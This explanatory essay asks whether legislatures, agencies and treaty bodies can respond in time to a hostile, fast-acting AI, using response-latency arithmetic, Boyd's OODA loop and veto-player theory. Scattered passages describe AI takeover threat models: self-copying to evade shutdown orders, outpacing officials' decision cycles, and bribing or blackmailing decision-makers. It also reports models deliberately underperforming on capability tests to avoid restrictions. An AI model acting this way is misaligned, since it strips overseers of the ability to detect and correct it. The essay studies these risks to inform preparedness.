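# Can human institutions decide fast enough to counter a fast-acting AI?

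## Why the speed of human decisions matters for AI risk

Governments usually answer a new danger with laws, treaties and official orders, which take months or years to produce. An AI system can act within seconds, and its developers can replace it with a more capable one within months. People who study AI risk therefore ask whether human institutions could decide and act soon enough if a powerful AI system turned against them or was no longer under anyone's control. The question is partly about computer science, but much of the relevant material comes from military theory, political science and the history of emergencies.

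The danger is loss of control, when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, uses the term only for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Others consider even human extinction plausible. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is among the most worried. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he calls the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, but grants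 that any number put on it is a subjective opinion.

### The argument

Discussions of superhuman AI often begin with apes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell speaks of the "gorilla problem": the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by accident, to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have, in a passage that Butterick quotes in *Domination*, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". If a superhuman AI would stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas, the outlook is poor. One natural reply is that humans differ from gorillas in the respect that counts, since gorillas cannot hold a meeting, sign a treaty or call out an army. The argument about speed grants that reply and then questions how much it is worth:

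1. Humans dominate other animals partly because humans plan, bargain and coordinate.
2. A hostile superhuman AI would therefore face an opponent of a kind that humans never faced among the animals.
3. Coordination protects people only if it finishes in time.
4. Human institutions may be too slow to finish in time.
5. So the protection that coordination offers may be empty.

Premise 1 is reasonably well supported, though the case for it is informal. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author admits to being no expert, points out that "the smarter animal wins" is not a general pattern in nature. Chimpanzees do not rule over the lions and leopards they live alongside, and the big cats kill them fairly often. Several commenters on the post reply that humans differ from other animals because they cooperate on a large scale and build up knowledge over generations.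 One cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich for the finding that chimpanzees beat people on some measures of raw ability, such as working memory. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* gives a similar example in house cats, which it credits with real skill at getting people to feed and nurse them. Cats can influence individual humans but not the overall arrangement, because people talk to one another and veterinarians organise, and the cats end up spayed.

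However, if cooperation explains human success better than cleverness does, an AI that cooperates with copies of itself would have the same advantage, and humans might well face an opponent that is also organised. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues expect in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that fully automating AI R&D could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models.

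This does not refute Premise 2, which requires only that humans be harder to beat than gorillas were. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans, unlike goldfish, have an understanding general enough to make sense of minds more capable than their own. An opponent who understands the situation can also negotiate. *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that relations between powerful agents overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference, and only exceptionally end in catastrophe. That may be true of agents who can hurt each other, but negotiators need something to offer or threaten, and they must still have it when the talks begin, so even this hopeful outcome depends on timing.

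Premise 3 is close to a truism, so the argument depends mainly on premise 4, which not everyone accepts. Tom Reed quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, as saying that agreement among fewer than ten people, most of them heads of AI companies and of a few countries, could slow the development of AI. A group that small could in principle agree in an afternoon, but Irving adds that none of the company heads wants to hear the argument. Many formal decisions also require the consent of more people than that (political scientists call people whose agreement a change requires "veto players").

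Whether institutions decide too slowly also depends on how fast the danger grows. Chan and colleagues are concerned with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months or less. They warn that the opportunity to act could close once it starts, as HotNews.ro reports in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. They also list obstacles that might prevent it, including limits on computing hardware, tasks that resist automation, and diminishing returns to research. If those obstacles hold, takeoff (the passage of AI from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability) could last long enough for ordinary politics to respond, and premise 4 would be false.

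### Falling behind a technology and falling behind an opponent

Complaints that government is too slow for AI conflate two problems. The older one is the pacing problem, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). In his account, a technology develops and affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. He gives the example of nanotechnology. About fifteen years earlier, he sat in discussions where people insisted that only binding law could govern it, but in 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to the field.

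The related Collingridge dilemma helps explain why waiting is both tempting and harmful. A technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its consequences, but by the time they are clear, it is embedded and hard to change. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, applies both the pacing problem and this dilemma to robots that run on general AI models. Rapid AI progress would make the pacing problem much worse even if every system did exactly what its makers wanted, because human thought and institutional timetables do not speed up along with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that if everything in history sped up equally, the only change would be that the same events took less time. They compare the actual mismatch to a century of normal technological progress in which every person is awake for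 only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The technologies in these cases do not react to attempts to govern them; nanoparticles behave the same whether or not a legislator drafts a bill about them. An adversary does react, so an institution that falls behind one has a different problem. Bengio and colleagues list evading oversight and preventing other actors from putting countermeasures in place among the abilities an AI system would need for loss of control. They also describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would bring restrictions. These laboratory results are not evidence of a plan for conquest, but they are a small-scale example of a rule changing what a system does, and thereby what its overseers can see. In military theory, John Boyd's decision cycle, or OODA loop, describes conflict between opponents who react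 to each other, with each side repeatedly observing, orienting itself, deciding and acting.

The two problems call for different remedies, and evidence about one can mislead about the other. Marchant's remedy for the pacing problem is "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes and private standards that no court directly enforces but that people can adopt quickly. He and a colleague collected 634 such programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that the programme did what it promised. The successful ones work through incentives, as when leading journals refuse to publish stem-cell research that breaks agreed standards. Such incentives can influence a company, but it is hard to see how they would influence an AI system that had already escaped its operators. Similarly, the long failure to legislate on nanotechnology is weak evidence of how fast an official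 with the legal power to order a data centre offline could do so.

Still, the pacing problem can make the adversarial one harder to handle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises the possibility that automated research would speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. A state years behind on monitoring rules will have fewer ways to detect a hostile system and fewer legal powers to stop it.

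### Response latency and the response window

A little arithmetic makes "in time" precise. Response latency, L, is the time from the first detectable sign of a threat to the moment a response takes effect:

L = detection + attribution + decision + execution

Detection ends when somebody notices the sign. Attribution establishes what is behind it, for instance whether a wave of intrusions comes from criminals or from an AI system acting without instructions. In the decision stage, someone with authority chooses a response, and execution carries it out. Liu divides governance lag similarly into the time until effects become reliably visible, the time until institutions respond to a verified signal, and the time until help reaches the people affected. He also insists that public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the lag. The same rule makes sense here, because announcing a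 response does not stop a rogue system.

The response window, W, is the time from the same first detectable sign to the point of no return, after which no available human response can change the outcome. That point may come before any visible takeover. A response is in time only if L is less than W.

Suppose, for illustration, that officials have 30 days to counter a fast-acting AI, but need 3 days to notice a warning sign, 7 to trace it, 120 to agree on a response and 2 to carry it out.

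| Invented case | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Execution | L | Within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decision | 3 | 7 | 120 | 2 | 132 | No |
| Fast decision | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 13 | Yes |
| Late detection | 40 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 50 | No |

Cutting the decision from 120 days to one means that a response that would have come far too late arrives with time to spare. The other three stages take 12 days, so any decision made in under 18 days would be fast enough, and a committee that can decide in two weeks would do. In the last case, the window closes before anyone notices the sign, so even an instant decision would come too late.

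Paul Christiano thinks part of the problem arises before the decision stage, although most complaints about slow government are about that stage. In an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) excerpts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to notice when things start to go wrong or to respond appropriately. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he also predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so people will rely on AI to review other AI. Faster legislatures would not make that development easier to follow.

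An adversarial AI can also both slow the human response and shorten the time available for it. Disguising a sign delays its detection. If the AI leaves no early sign, the window for responding opens later but still closes at the same point of no return.

The formula is a simplification. Stages can overlap: a company can disconnect a suspicious system while investigators are still tracing what it did, which shortens L but causes some false alarms. A timely response can also be the wrong one. And nobody will know W beforehand, so the useful measure in practice is the probability that L is less than W, which averages can obscure. For example, if the window is equally likely to be 5 days or 55, it averages 30 days, but a 13-day response would be too late half the time.

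### Deliberating before the crisis

The main reply to the argument is that people can deliberate before the alarm sounds, whereas premise 4 assumes that they start only then. A legislature can spend its 120 days beforehand, debating which signs would justify which measures and who may order them. That leaves only the execution for later, perhaps with a short check that the agreed conditions hold. The second row of the table describes these remaining steps.

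Preparing in advance also lets people act quickly without deciding in a hurry, and hurried decisions tend to be bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his answer to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that some measures are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. According to InfoCom, Chan and colleagues want governments to draw up contingency plans before one begins.

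Planning ahead shortens the decision stage and, with rehearsal, perhaps the execution, but someone still has to detect the threat. A plan also covers only the contingencies that somebody foresaw. Someone must still judge whether the agreed conditions hold, and officials can spend weeks arguing over that too. An adversary that knows the conditions may avoid meeting them, much as the models in the experiments above did worse on tests when good results would have brought restrictions.

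Planning ahead also means acting on thin evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. They still think that managing loss of control could require substantial preparation, even though it is uncertain whether or when it will happen. If the reply that societies can plan ahead succeeds, the argument shows only that coordination offers no real protection to societies that put it off.

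### Where evidence can come from

Evidence about response latency is the easier kind to find. Parliamentary records and histories of treaties and emergencies include dates that show how long decisions took, though in most of these cases no opponent was trying to cause delay. Cases in which officials or commanders held authority in advance test whether early deliberation saves time later. The AI incidents of 2026 show how long it took to detect actual AI agents and carry out a response against them, but Christiano notes that the agents in the best-known incident, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, lacked the ambition to take over fully. Legal texts show which triggers for action exist on paper, and exercises give some idea of whether people would use them.

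No one has observed a point of no return of this kind, so estimates of the response window's length have to come from theory and forecasts.

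## What military theory says about faster decision cycles

The best-known theory of why speed wins conflicts comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot who served briefly in the Korean War and then taught aerial tactics. After retiring from the Air Force in 1975, he spent years giving and revising a set of briefings for audiences that ranged from Marine officers to members of Congress. The main collection, Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), reproduces his slides as they stood in August 1987. He published almost nothing else, which is one reason people disagree about what he meant. Brown and Osinga, in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), went back to recordings of his lectures because so many readers had formed their own interpretations of his ideas.

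Boyd started from air combat. If a fighter can gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent, it can choose when to fight and can make a pursuer overshoot. Boyd called these abrupt changes "fast transients" and generalised from them. He argued that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's decision cycle (OODA loop).

### The four stages

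Observation takes in information, including the results of one's own earlier actions. Orientation makes sense of it, decision selects a response, and action carries it out. Popular accounts draw this as a circle, and Boyd still described a plain sequence in 1989, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. He gave up the circle while preparing his last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*. In Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), the colleague who drew the computer version of the new diagram recalls receiving a pencil draft in early 1995 and then arguing with Boyd mostly about the arrows inside the orientation box.

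The finished diagram, which Air University's *Errata* prints in full, labels decision a "hypothesis" and action a "test". A decision is a guess about what will work, and the action shows whether the guess was right. Feedback from both returns to observation. Arrows labeled "implicit guidance and control" also run straight from orientation to action and to observation. The arrow to action means that people with enough experience can act without stopping to decide, as a driver does when braking. The arrow to observation means that what people already believe affects where they look.

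Boyd considered orientation the most important stage because it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". It consists of the images of the world that people form from their genetic heritage, culture, previous experience and present circumstances, and it also involves pulling those images apart and recombining the pieces. Boyd asked his audiences to imagine taking the skis from a ski slope, the outboard motor from a boat, the handlebars from a bicycle and the rubber treads from a toy tank, and to forget everything else. Together the pieces make a snowmobile, but people who can think of treads only as parts of tanks won't see it.

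Boyd's stages correspond roughly to the four parts of response latency, but his diagram also shows the stages depending on one another. A side that has misunderstood its situation will choose the wrong action however quickly it decides, and will then look for the results in the wrong places.

### Getting inside an opponent's cycle

A commander gets inside an opponent's loop by changing the situation before the opponent's response takes effect, so that the opponent responds to a situation that no longer exists. Price (2023) says this forces the opponent to observe, orient and decide again. Boyd wanted commanders to speed themselves up and slow the adversary down. He expected the adversary to become confused, over-react to some events and under-react to others, and finally collapse. The historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* (From Balloons to Drones), compares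 the loser to a chess player who gets only one move for every two the opponent makes.

The gap can be much larger than two moves to one. Suppose side A completes a cycle every hour and side B every week. B surveys the situation at noon on Monday, spends the week interpreting it and debating a response, and its response takes effect at noon the following Monday. By then A has completed 7 × 24 = 168 cycles, so B's response is based on information that is 168 moves old. That response stays in effect for another week, and just before the next one replaces it, the information is 336 moves old.

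Suppose officials learn on Monday that a rogue AI system is running in a certain data centre, and they seek an order to shut the centre down. On Tuesday the system copies itself elsewhere. The order takes effect a week later as intended, but the system no longer needs that data centre, so the officials begin again. The point of no return may still be months away, so each response arrives within the response window but fails because the system has already moved.

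The damage depends on the ratio between the two cycles, which B can improve by speeding up its own cycle or slowing A's. If B shortens its cycle to a day, A makes 24 moves in that time. If B still takes a week but holds A to one move a day, A makes only seven. Boyd recommended a similar delaying strategy against blitzkrieg, the fast armoured offensives of the Second World War. Defenders were to harass and delay the attacking columns until they lost momentum and cohesion, and only then counterattack. Restricting an AI system's network access might likewise slow it down, if the restrictions were in place before it began to act.

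### A parliament is not a pilot

Boyd expected different parts of an army to move at different speeds. Each level, from the platoon to the whole theatre of war, has its own cycle, which lengthens as the number of events to consider grows. He thought the fast rhythm of the lower levels should work within the slower rhythm and larger pattern of the higher ones, so he wanted commanders to decentralise tactics and centralise strategy. It would therefore be a mistake to put a parliament in B's place and conclude that it must lose.

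In this model, a parliament belongs at the slow end. It does not have to answer each of an adversary's moves, because it makes rules that cover thousands of them, and regulators, police and company security teams act within those rules. If the law already exists, the relevant comparison is between the speed of the AI system and that of the people on duty. This is a serious objection to the premise that human institutions are too slow, since the usual evidence for that premise is the pace of legislation.

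To decide quickly, subordinates need to share an outlook with their superiors as well as have legal authority. Boyd took his model of fast subordinates from the German army, and he quotes General Günther Blumentritt, who credited a body of officers with the same training "during the long years of peace", the same way of thinking and even the same way of speaking. Orders worked like a contract. The subordinate agreed to serve the superior's purpose and was left to choose the means, but could object that the task was impossible or the resources too small. Boyd thought that without a common outlook superiors could not grant this freedom and still keep the effort coherent. The army's speed at the front therefore depended on years of preparation. A new agency, with staff from several ministries who disagree about what a dangerous AI system looks like, would not have a common outlook on the day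 its powers took effect.

Where no law gives the lower bodies authority, they have no larger pattern to work within and must wait for the legislature, so the relevant decision cycle is a week or much longer. Even with authority, the people on duty may be too slow. If an engineer needs an hour to respond to a system that acts every second, the system makes 3,600 moves in that time, a larger gap in speed than the one between an hour and a week. Delegating decisions to a lower level helps only if somebody at that level can keep up, or if the system's fast moves make little difference.

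An adversary can also get around the rule itself. Suppose a law lets an agency disconnect any large data centre, but the AI system spreads across many small machines that the law does not mention. The question then goes back to parliament, however quick the agency is. Boyd's account of the German offensive of 1918 shows how fast units can fail under a slow or mistaken command. German platoons and battalions broke through, but the offensive failed at the level of armies. Boyd partly blames General Ludendorff, who sent reserves against hardened resistance when his own concept called for exploiting the gaps. He also blames exhausted troops, inflexible supply and poor communications. Human institutions are therefore safer the less often an opponent can force a question back up to a slower body such as parliament. A rule about what must happen to any system outside its operator's control would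 cover more unexpected cases than one about particular machines, though officials would find it harder to apply.

### Objections and replies

The popular summary of Boyd is that the shorter loop always wins, which INFORMS (2010) calls an over-simplification. Boyd encouraged this reading with a slide, reproduced by Slightly East of New (2010), that says, "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Frans Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War*, the book version of his 2005 doctoral thesis on the full range of Boyd's work, finds the usual interpretation of the loop incomplete. According to a review by Historyguy99, Osinga also rejects the opposite view, that the concept has no validity. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) includes a passage on Boyd that puts relative tempo and variety of rhythm above absolute speed. Boyd also warned in his slides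 that rapidity without harmony and initiative ends in chaos.

Jim Storr, a British officer, denies that there is any such loop. An army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to execute it, so its loop should last 36 hours or more, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. He argues that they could do so because soldiers observe and orient continuously and decide only now and then. This is a good objection to the loop, and it affects the example of the hour and the week. B could begin a new cycle every day without waiting for the last one to finish, and would then produce seven responses a week. But each response would be based on week-old information unless B corrected the response shortly before acting.

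Storr also interviewed air aces, and he uses their accounts as evidence against the theory in air combat, where it originated. In *Beakley on Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, Beakley concedes that many kills came without one pilot ever seeing the other. He replies that Boyd used air combat to illustrate how a better tempo can create a mismatch that one side can exploit, and that the illustration is appropriate in many instances but not in all. That defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up any claim that the theory is a general law.

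In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021), the defence analyst Owen Daniels objects to applying the loop to AI. He argues that faster decisions are not necessarily better, because a side can go through its own cycle so quickly that it loses track of what the adversary is doing. Acting at the right moment may be worth more than acting early. He also doubts that a model of one pilot against another scales up to strategy, where many people work at different paces and one corrupted observation can affect all of their decisions. He finds AI limited at both observing and orienting. Image recognition at the time was unreliable outside certain conditions, recognising an object's form does not amount to understanding its purpose, and inadequate training data can mislead a system at either stage. More data can also leave a commander with more to sort through.

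The opposing case is that machines will take over the whole cycle. Michael Raska predicts in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025) that within two decades AI-driven loops will run far faster than humans can respond. As current evidence, he cites the war in Ukraine, where AI takes seconds to sift drone footage that would take human operators hours, and flags targets for commanders. This is an enormous gain in observation and in one narrow kind of interpretation, but it does not show that the software understands what the enemy is trying to do.

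However, Daniels was writing in 2021 about narrow systems for tasks such as recognising images and predicting maintenance needs. AI models now do more interpretation than those systems did. In the experiments described earlier, models scored lower on tests after learning that high scores would bring restrictions, which looks like a form of orientation. It is unclear whether a hostile AI system would understand governments and armies well enough to exploit its speed. If it misunderstood them, it would make mistakes quickly. Daniels's warning against assuming that an adversary thinks as we do applies to both sides, since officials may find an AI system at least as hard to understand as it finds them.

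Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, a reply from Boyd's own circle, describes how a side may still keep the initiative against an opponent with inherently faster loops. The slower side must be able to monitor how its opponent understands the situation, while the opponent cannot do the same to it. It can then confuse the opponent and may keep the initiative, at least while it presses its advantage. This is encouraging for humans if overseers can reliably read an AI system's reasoning while keeping their own plans hidden from it. If the AI system can read the officials' messages and they cannot follow its reasoning, it has the better orientation as well as the faster loop.

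On this account, Boyd would have called A's loop "quicker" because A controlled the pace and shape of the action. This reply reconciles the theory with cases in which the slower side wins, but "quicker" then no longer means "taking less time", so comparing cycle times is not enough to predict a winner.

The historical evidence has a similar weakness. Boyd opens with the German defeat of France in 1940, American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s in Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976, all successes for the side he considered quicker. His list of blitzkrieg campaigns contains twelve successes and five failures, including the Ardennes offensive of 1944–45, but he selected the campaigns himself and did not compare them with a similar set of slower ones. He also notes that the Germans outnumbered the Poles in 1939, which would have helped them at any tempo. His editor Grant Hammond gives a kill ratio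 against MiGs of 10 to 1 in Korea but nearer 1 to 1 in Vietnam, where American missiles also performed much worse than advertised. These ratios depend on weapons and training as well as the speed of decisions.

Boyd says that guerrillas also operate inside their opponents' loops, and he counts the 22-year Chinese campaign of 1927–49 among their successes. If operating inside an opponent's loop can describe both that campaign and a conquest of a few weeks, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. The guerrilla cases do suggest that a side can lose many exchanges and still win if it survives, but that doesn't help once an adversary has passed the point of no return.

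### How much a faster cycle is worth

Boyd argues that speed helps because the faster side can make the slower side's deliberations obsolete while it is still deliberating. How much this matters depends on the chance, p, that a single move by the faster side makes the slower side's plan useless. If we assume for simplicity that the moves are independent, the chance that the plan is still good after n moves is (1 − p)ⁿ.

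| Chance that one move spoils the plan | Plan still good after 24 moves | After 168 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 85% |
| 1% | 79% | 18% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.02% |

These values are invented, but they show that the same gap in speed can do the slower side very little harm or almost complete harm. An order against one building has a high p when the target can copy itself. A plan to cut the power everywhere the system could run would have a much lower p, if anyone could carry it out. Assuming independence also understates the slower side's disadvantage, because an opponent that knows the plan will not move at random and may need only one well-chosen move. Boyd's slides give no value for p, and we could learn little about software from a value based on dogfights or tank battles.

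## Why more required approvals mean slower decisions

When existing rules do not cover a threat, the question goes back to a legislature or an international conference, where several people or groups must agree before anything changes. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls them veto players, and his book *Veto Players* (2002) presents the best-known theory of them. A constitution names some of them, such as the president, the House and the Senate in the United States. Party politics adds others, since a coalition government usually needs the consent of each party in it. Tsebelis counts many veto players in both the United States and Italy, which have little else in common politically, but only one each in Britain and Greece.

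### The changes that every veto player prefers

The theory compares possible policies with the status quo, the policy already in force. Each veto player has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If it is empty, the status quo stays. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, draws the winset as the overlap of circles for two issues, but a single scale is enough to explain it.

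Suppose controls on AI range from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete ban), and the law is now at 2. The table shows the preferences of four invented veto players, first with the law at 2 and then with the law at 0.

| Veto player | Ideal | Prefers to a law at 2 | Prefers to a law at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower chamber | 6 | Between 2 and 10 | Anything above 0 |
| Upper chamber | 4 | Between 2 and 6 | Between 0 and 8 |
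| Regulator | 5 | Between 2 and 8 | Between 0 and 10 |
| President | 1 | Between 0 and 2 | Between 0 and 2 |

If only the lower chamber has a veto, it can move the law anywhere between 2 and 10. If the upper chamber must also agree, the winset shrinks to policies between 2 and 6. Giving the regulator a veto changes nothing, because its ideal policy lies between those of the two chambers, so it likes every change that both of them like. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Adding the president's veto empties the winset, because he wants weaker controls and everyone else wants stronger ones.

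Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because any policy that all n + 1 players prefer to the status quo is one that the first n also prefer. This holds for any number of issues. But the winset may stay the same, as the regulator's case shows, so counting veto players can mislead. A small winset makes major change harder, which Tsebelis calls "policy stability".

He adds that "status quo" is shorthand for whatever happens if the players fail to agree, which may be worse than what they have now. This matters for AI because a law can stop working while its text stays the same. Suppose AI systems learn to evade the controls, so that the law at 2 protects people no better than a law at 0. The president and the others would now all accept anything between 0 and 2, so the winset is no longer empty. But the four can agree at most to restore the protection they have lost, and they have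 to notice the loss first.

### From stability to delay

Tsebelis's proof establishes which changes can pass, but not how long they take. A Cambridge textbook chapter also called *Veto Players* notes that the basic result comes from a framework that ignores the dynamics of decision making. In the standard version, according to *Veto players in presidential regimes*, a proposal that every veto player prefers passes without resistance. The Russell Sage Foundation's short profile *George Tsebelis* nevertheless presents the theory as one about the pace of legislative change. That inference is reasonable, but it needs further assumptions about how long people take to approve a proposal or to find one that everybody will accept.

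Tsebelis's own data concern how often laws pass, which is closer to speed. He examined laws on working time and working conditions in parliamentary democracies, and found that countries with few veto players passed major laws more often than countries with many, particularly if the many were far apart ideologically. Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but few of them were major, so a legislature can pass many laws and still be unable to make drastic changes.

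Suppose a measure needs four approvals, each takes three months on average, and nobody refuses. Assume the waits are independent and exponentially distributed, so the chance that an office approves the measure next week is the same however long it has had the file. If the four offices consider the measure in turn, the average total is 4 × 3 = 12 months. If they all start at once, the measure waits only for the slowest office, which takes 6.25 months on average. The first approval takes 3/4 of a month on average because four offices are working at once, and the next three take another 3/3, 3/2 and 3 months as fewer offices remain.

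| Approvals | Average in sequence | Average in parallel | Chance that parallel approvals finish within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 28% |
| 4 | 12 months | 6.25 months | 0.6% |
| 8 | 24 months | 8.15 months | 0.004% |

In this model, seeking four approvals at the same time saves more time than removing one of them, but it would still help little against a threat that leaves a month to respond. The exponential assumption is too pessimistic where a deadline applies. An American president, for example, has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. The assumption also implies that everyone eventually says yes, which is too optimistic.

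Negotiators can also lose time looking for a text that everybody accepts. Suppose that in each round of talks every member accepts the text on the table with probability 0.95, independently of the other members and of earlier rounds. The chance that n members all accept is 0.95ⁿ. For 27 members, the size of the European Union, that is about 25%, so agreement takes four rounds on average. For 195 members, roughly the number of states in the world, it is about 0.005%, so agreement takes about 22,000 rounds on average. At one round a month, the talks would last more than 1,800 years. States have concluded near-universal treaties much faster than that, so the independence assumption must be badly wrong.

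### When members move together

Members do not decide independently, partly because they can share alarm. Suppose that in one round out of ten, a shocking event makes every member accept, while the other nine rounds go as before. The 195 members then agree after about ten rounds. Pressure from a powerful state or from voters can have a similar effect. Shared complacency has the opposite effect, since every member might refuse if an AI system seemed harmless.

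Members can also win each other's consent by offering something in return. Tsebelis leaves these side payments out of his theory because, once a player can trade a vote today for a favour on another issue, almost any outcome becomes acceptable and systematic analysis becomes impossible. Politicians often make such trades. In *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*, Shutt and Figueroa report that President Trump expected to tell the new Congress's leaders that he would veto bills "unless you want to do this and this and this". Such a threat can start a deal, but it can also cause delay, because a member whose consent is indispensable may get more by agreeing last.

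An adversary could exploit the same weakness. If a hostile AI system had a 5% chance of bribing, deceiving or blackmailing any given member, it would have about a 75% chance of blocking a decision in a 27-member body that requires unanimity. To block a decision that requires a simple majority, it would have to sway 14 members.

### The Congress elected in November 2026

In the United States, a law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, or of two-thirds of each chamber if the president objects. A minority of senators can also block a vote by prolonging debate (a filibuster), and ending the debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) uses the filibuster to explain a result that seems to contradict his theory. David Mayhew had found that Congress passes about as many significant laws when the parties divide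 control of the government as when one party controls all of it. Tsebelis replies that, because of the filibuster, laws need support from both parties in either case. This is plausible, though he already knew the result he was explaining.

Democrats won 56 Senate seats in November 2026, counting two independents who sit with them. They had at least 259 of the 435 House seats on 2 December, with three races still open (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). Minnesota expected to certify a recount on 8 December, and Louisiana planned two runoffs for 12 December. Republicans had at least 173 House seats (The Korea Times, 2026, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*), so Democrats will have between 259 and 262.

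| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats hold | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259–262 | 28–31 |

These figures assume that every member votes and that the Democrats stay united. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks a strong AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, because there is concern about AI in both parties. He expects overriding a veto to be much harder, since Trump opposes binding rules, and warns that a bill weak enough to attract the extra Republicans might not be especially useful. He sees signs that a few specific measures could win supermajorities, including mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches". Incident reports would at least help with detection.

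Going from four Republican senators' votes to eleven may be easier than it looks. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson interviewed the political scientist Sarah Binder, who said that a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators sit near the ideological centre. If she is right, Republican senators' votes are far from independent. But even with a dozen Republican senators, the bill would also need about thirty Republicans in the House.

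Broad agreement also lets Congress work faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a House procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments if two-thirds of those voting support the bill. The Senate can set aside its formal rules if no senator objects, whereas ending a filibuster takes several days. A House coalition large enough to override a veto could therefore pass a bill in an afternoon, while bills with barely enough support take longer.

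Wiblin guesses that only another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce the votes to override him. If so, the decision stage would not begin until after that event, when much of the time to respond might already have passed.

Legislators can sometimes go around a veto player. Wiblin suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export restrictions to that year's bill. But such bills follow a budget calendar, and a fast-acting AI could do harm before the next one passes. Mesa explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that abolishing the filibuster would take only 51 senators. Even then, the president could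 still veto the bills that got through.

These thresholds apply only to new laws. Where existing law already lets a president act, much depends on whether that one person wants to.

### Majority, qualified majority and consensus

Decision rules differ in how much disagreement they tolerate. Under a consensus rule, any member can block a decision. A simple majority can ignore almost half the members, and qualified majorities fall in between. In the 27-member model above, tolerating one dissenter raises the share of successful rounds from 25% to 61%, and tolerating two raises it to 85%. Tsebelis reaches a compatible result geometrically. As the required majority rises, the winset (the set of proposals that can defeat the status quo) shrinks and can disappear altogether, which almost never happens under a simple majority.

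His main example is the European Community, whose governments decided by unanimity in practice until the Single European Act of 1987 brought qualified-majority voting into use. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The Act also committed the governments to finishing the market by the end of 1992, so the voting rule was probably not the only reason they finished it so quickly.

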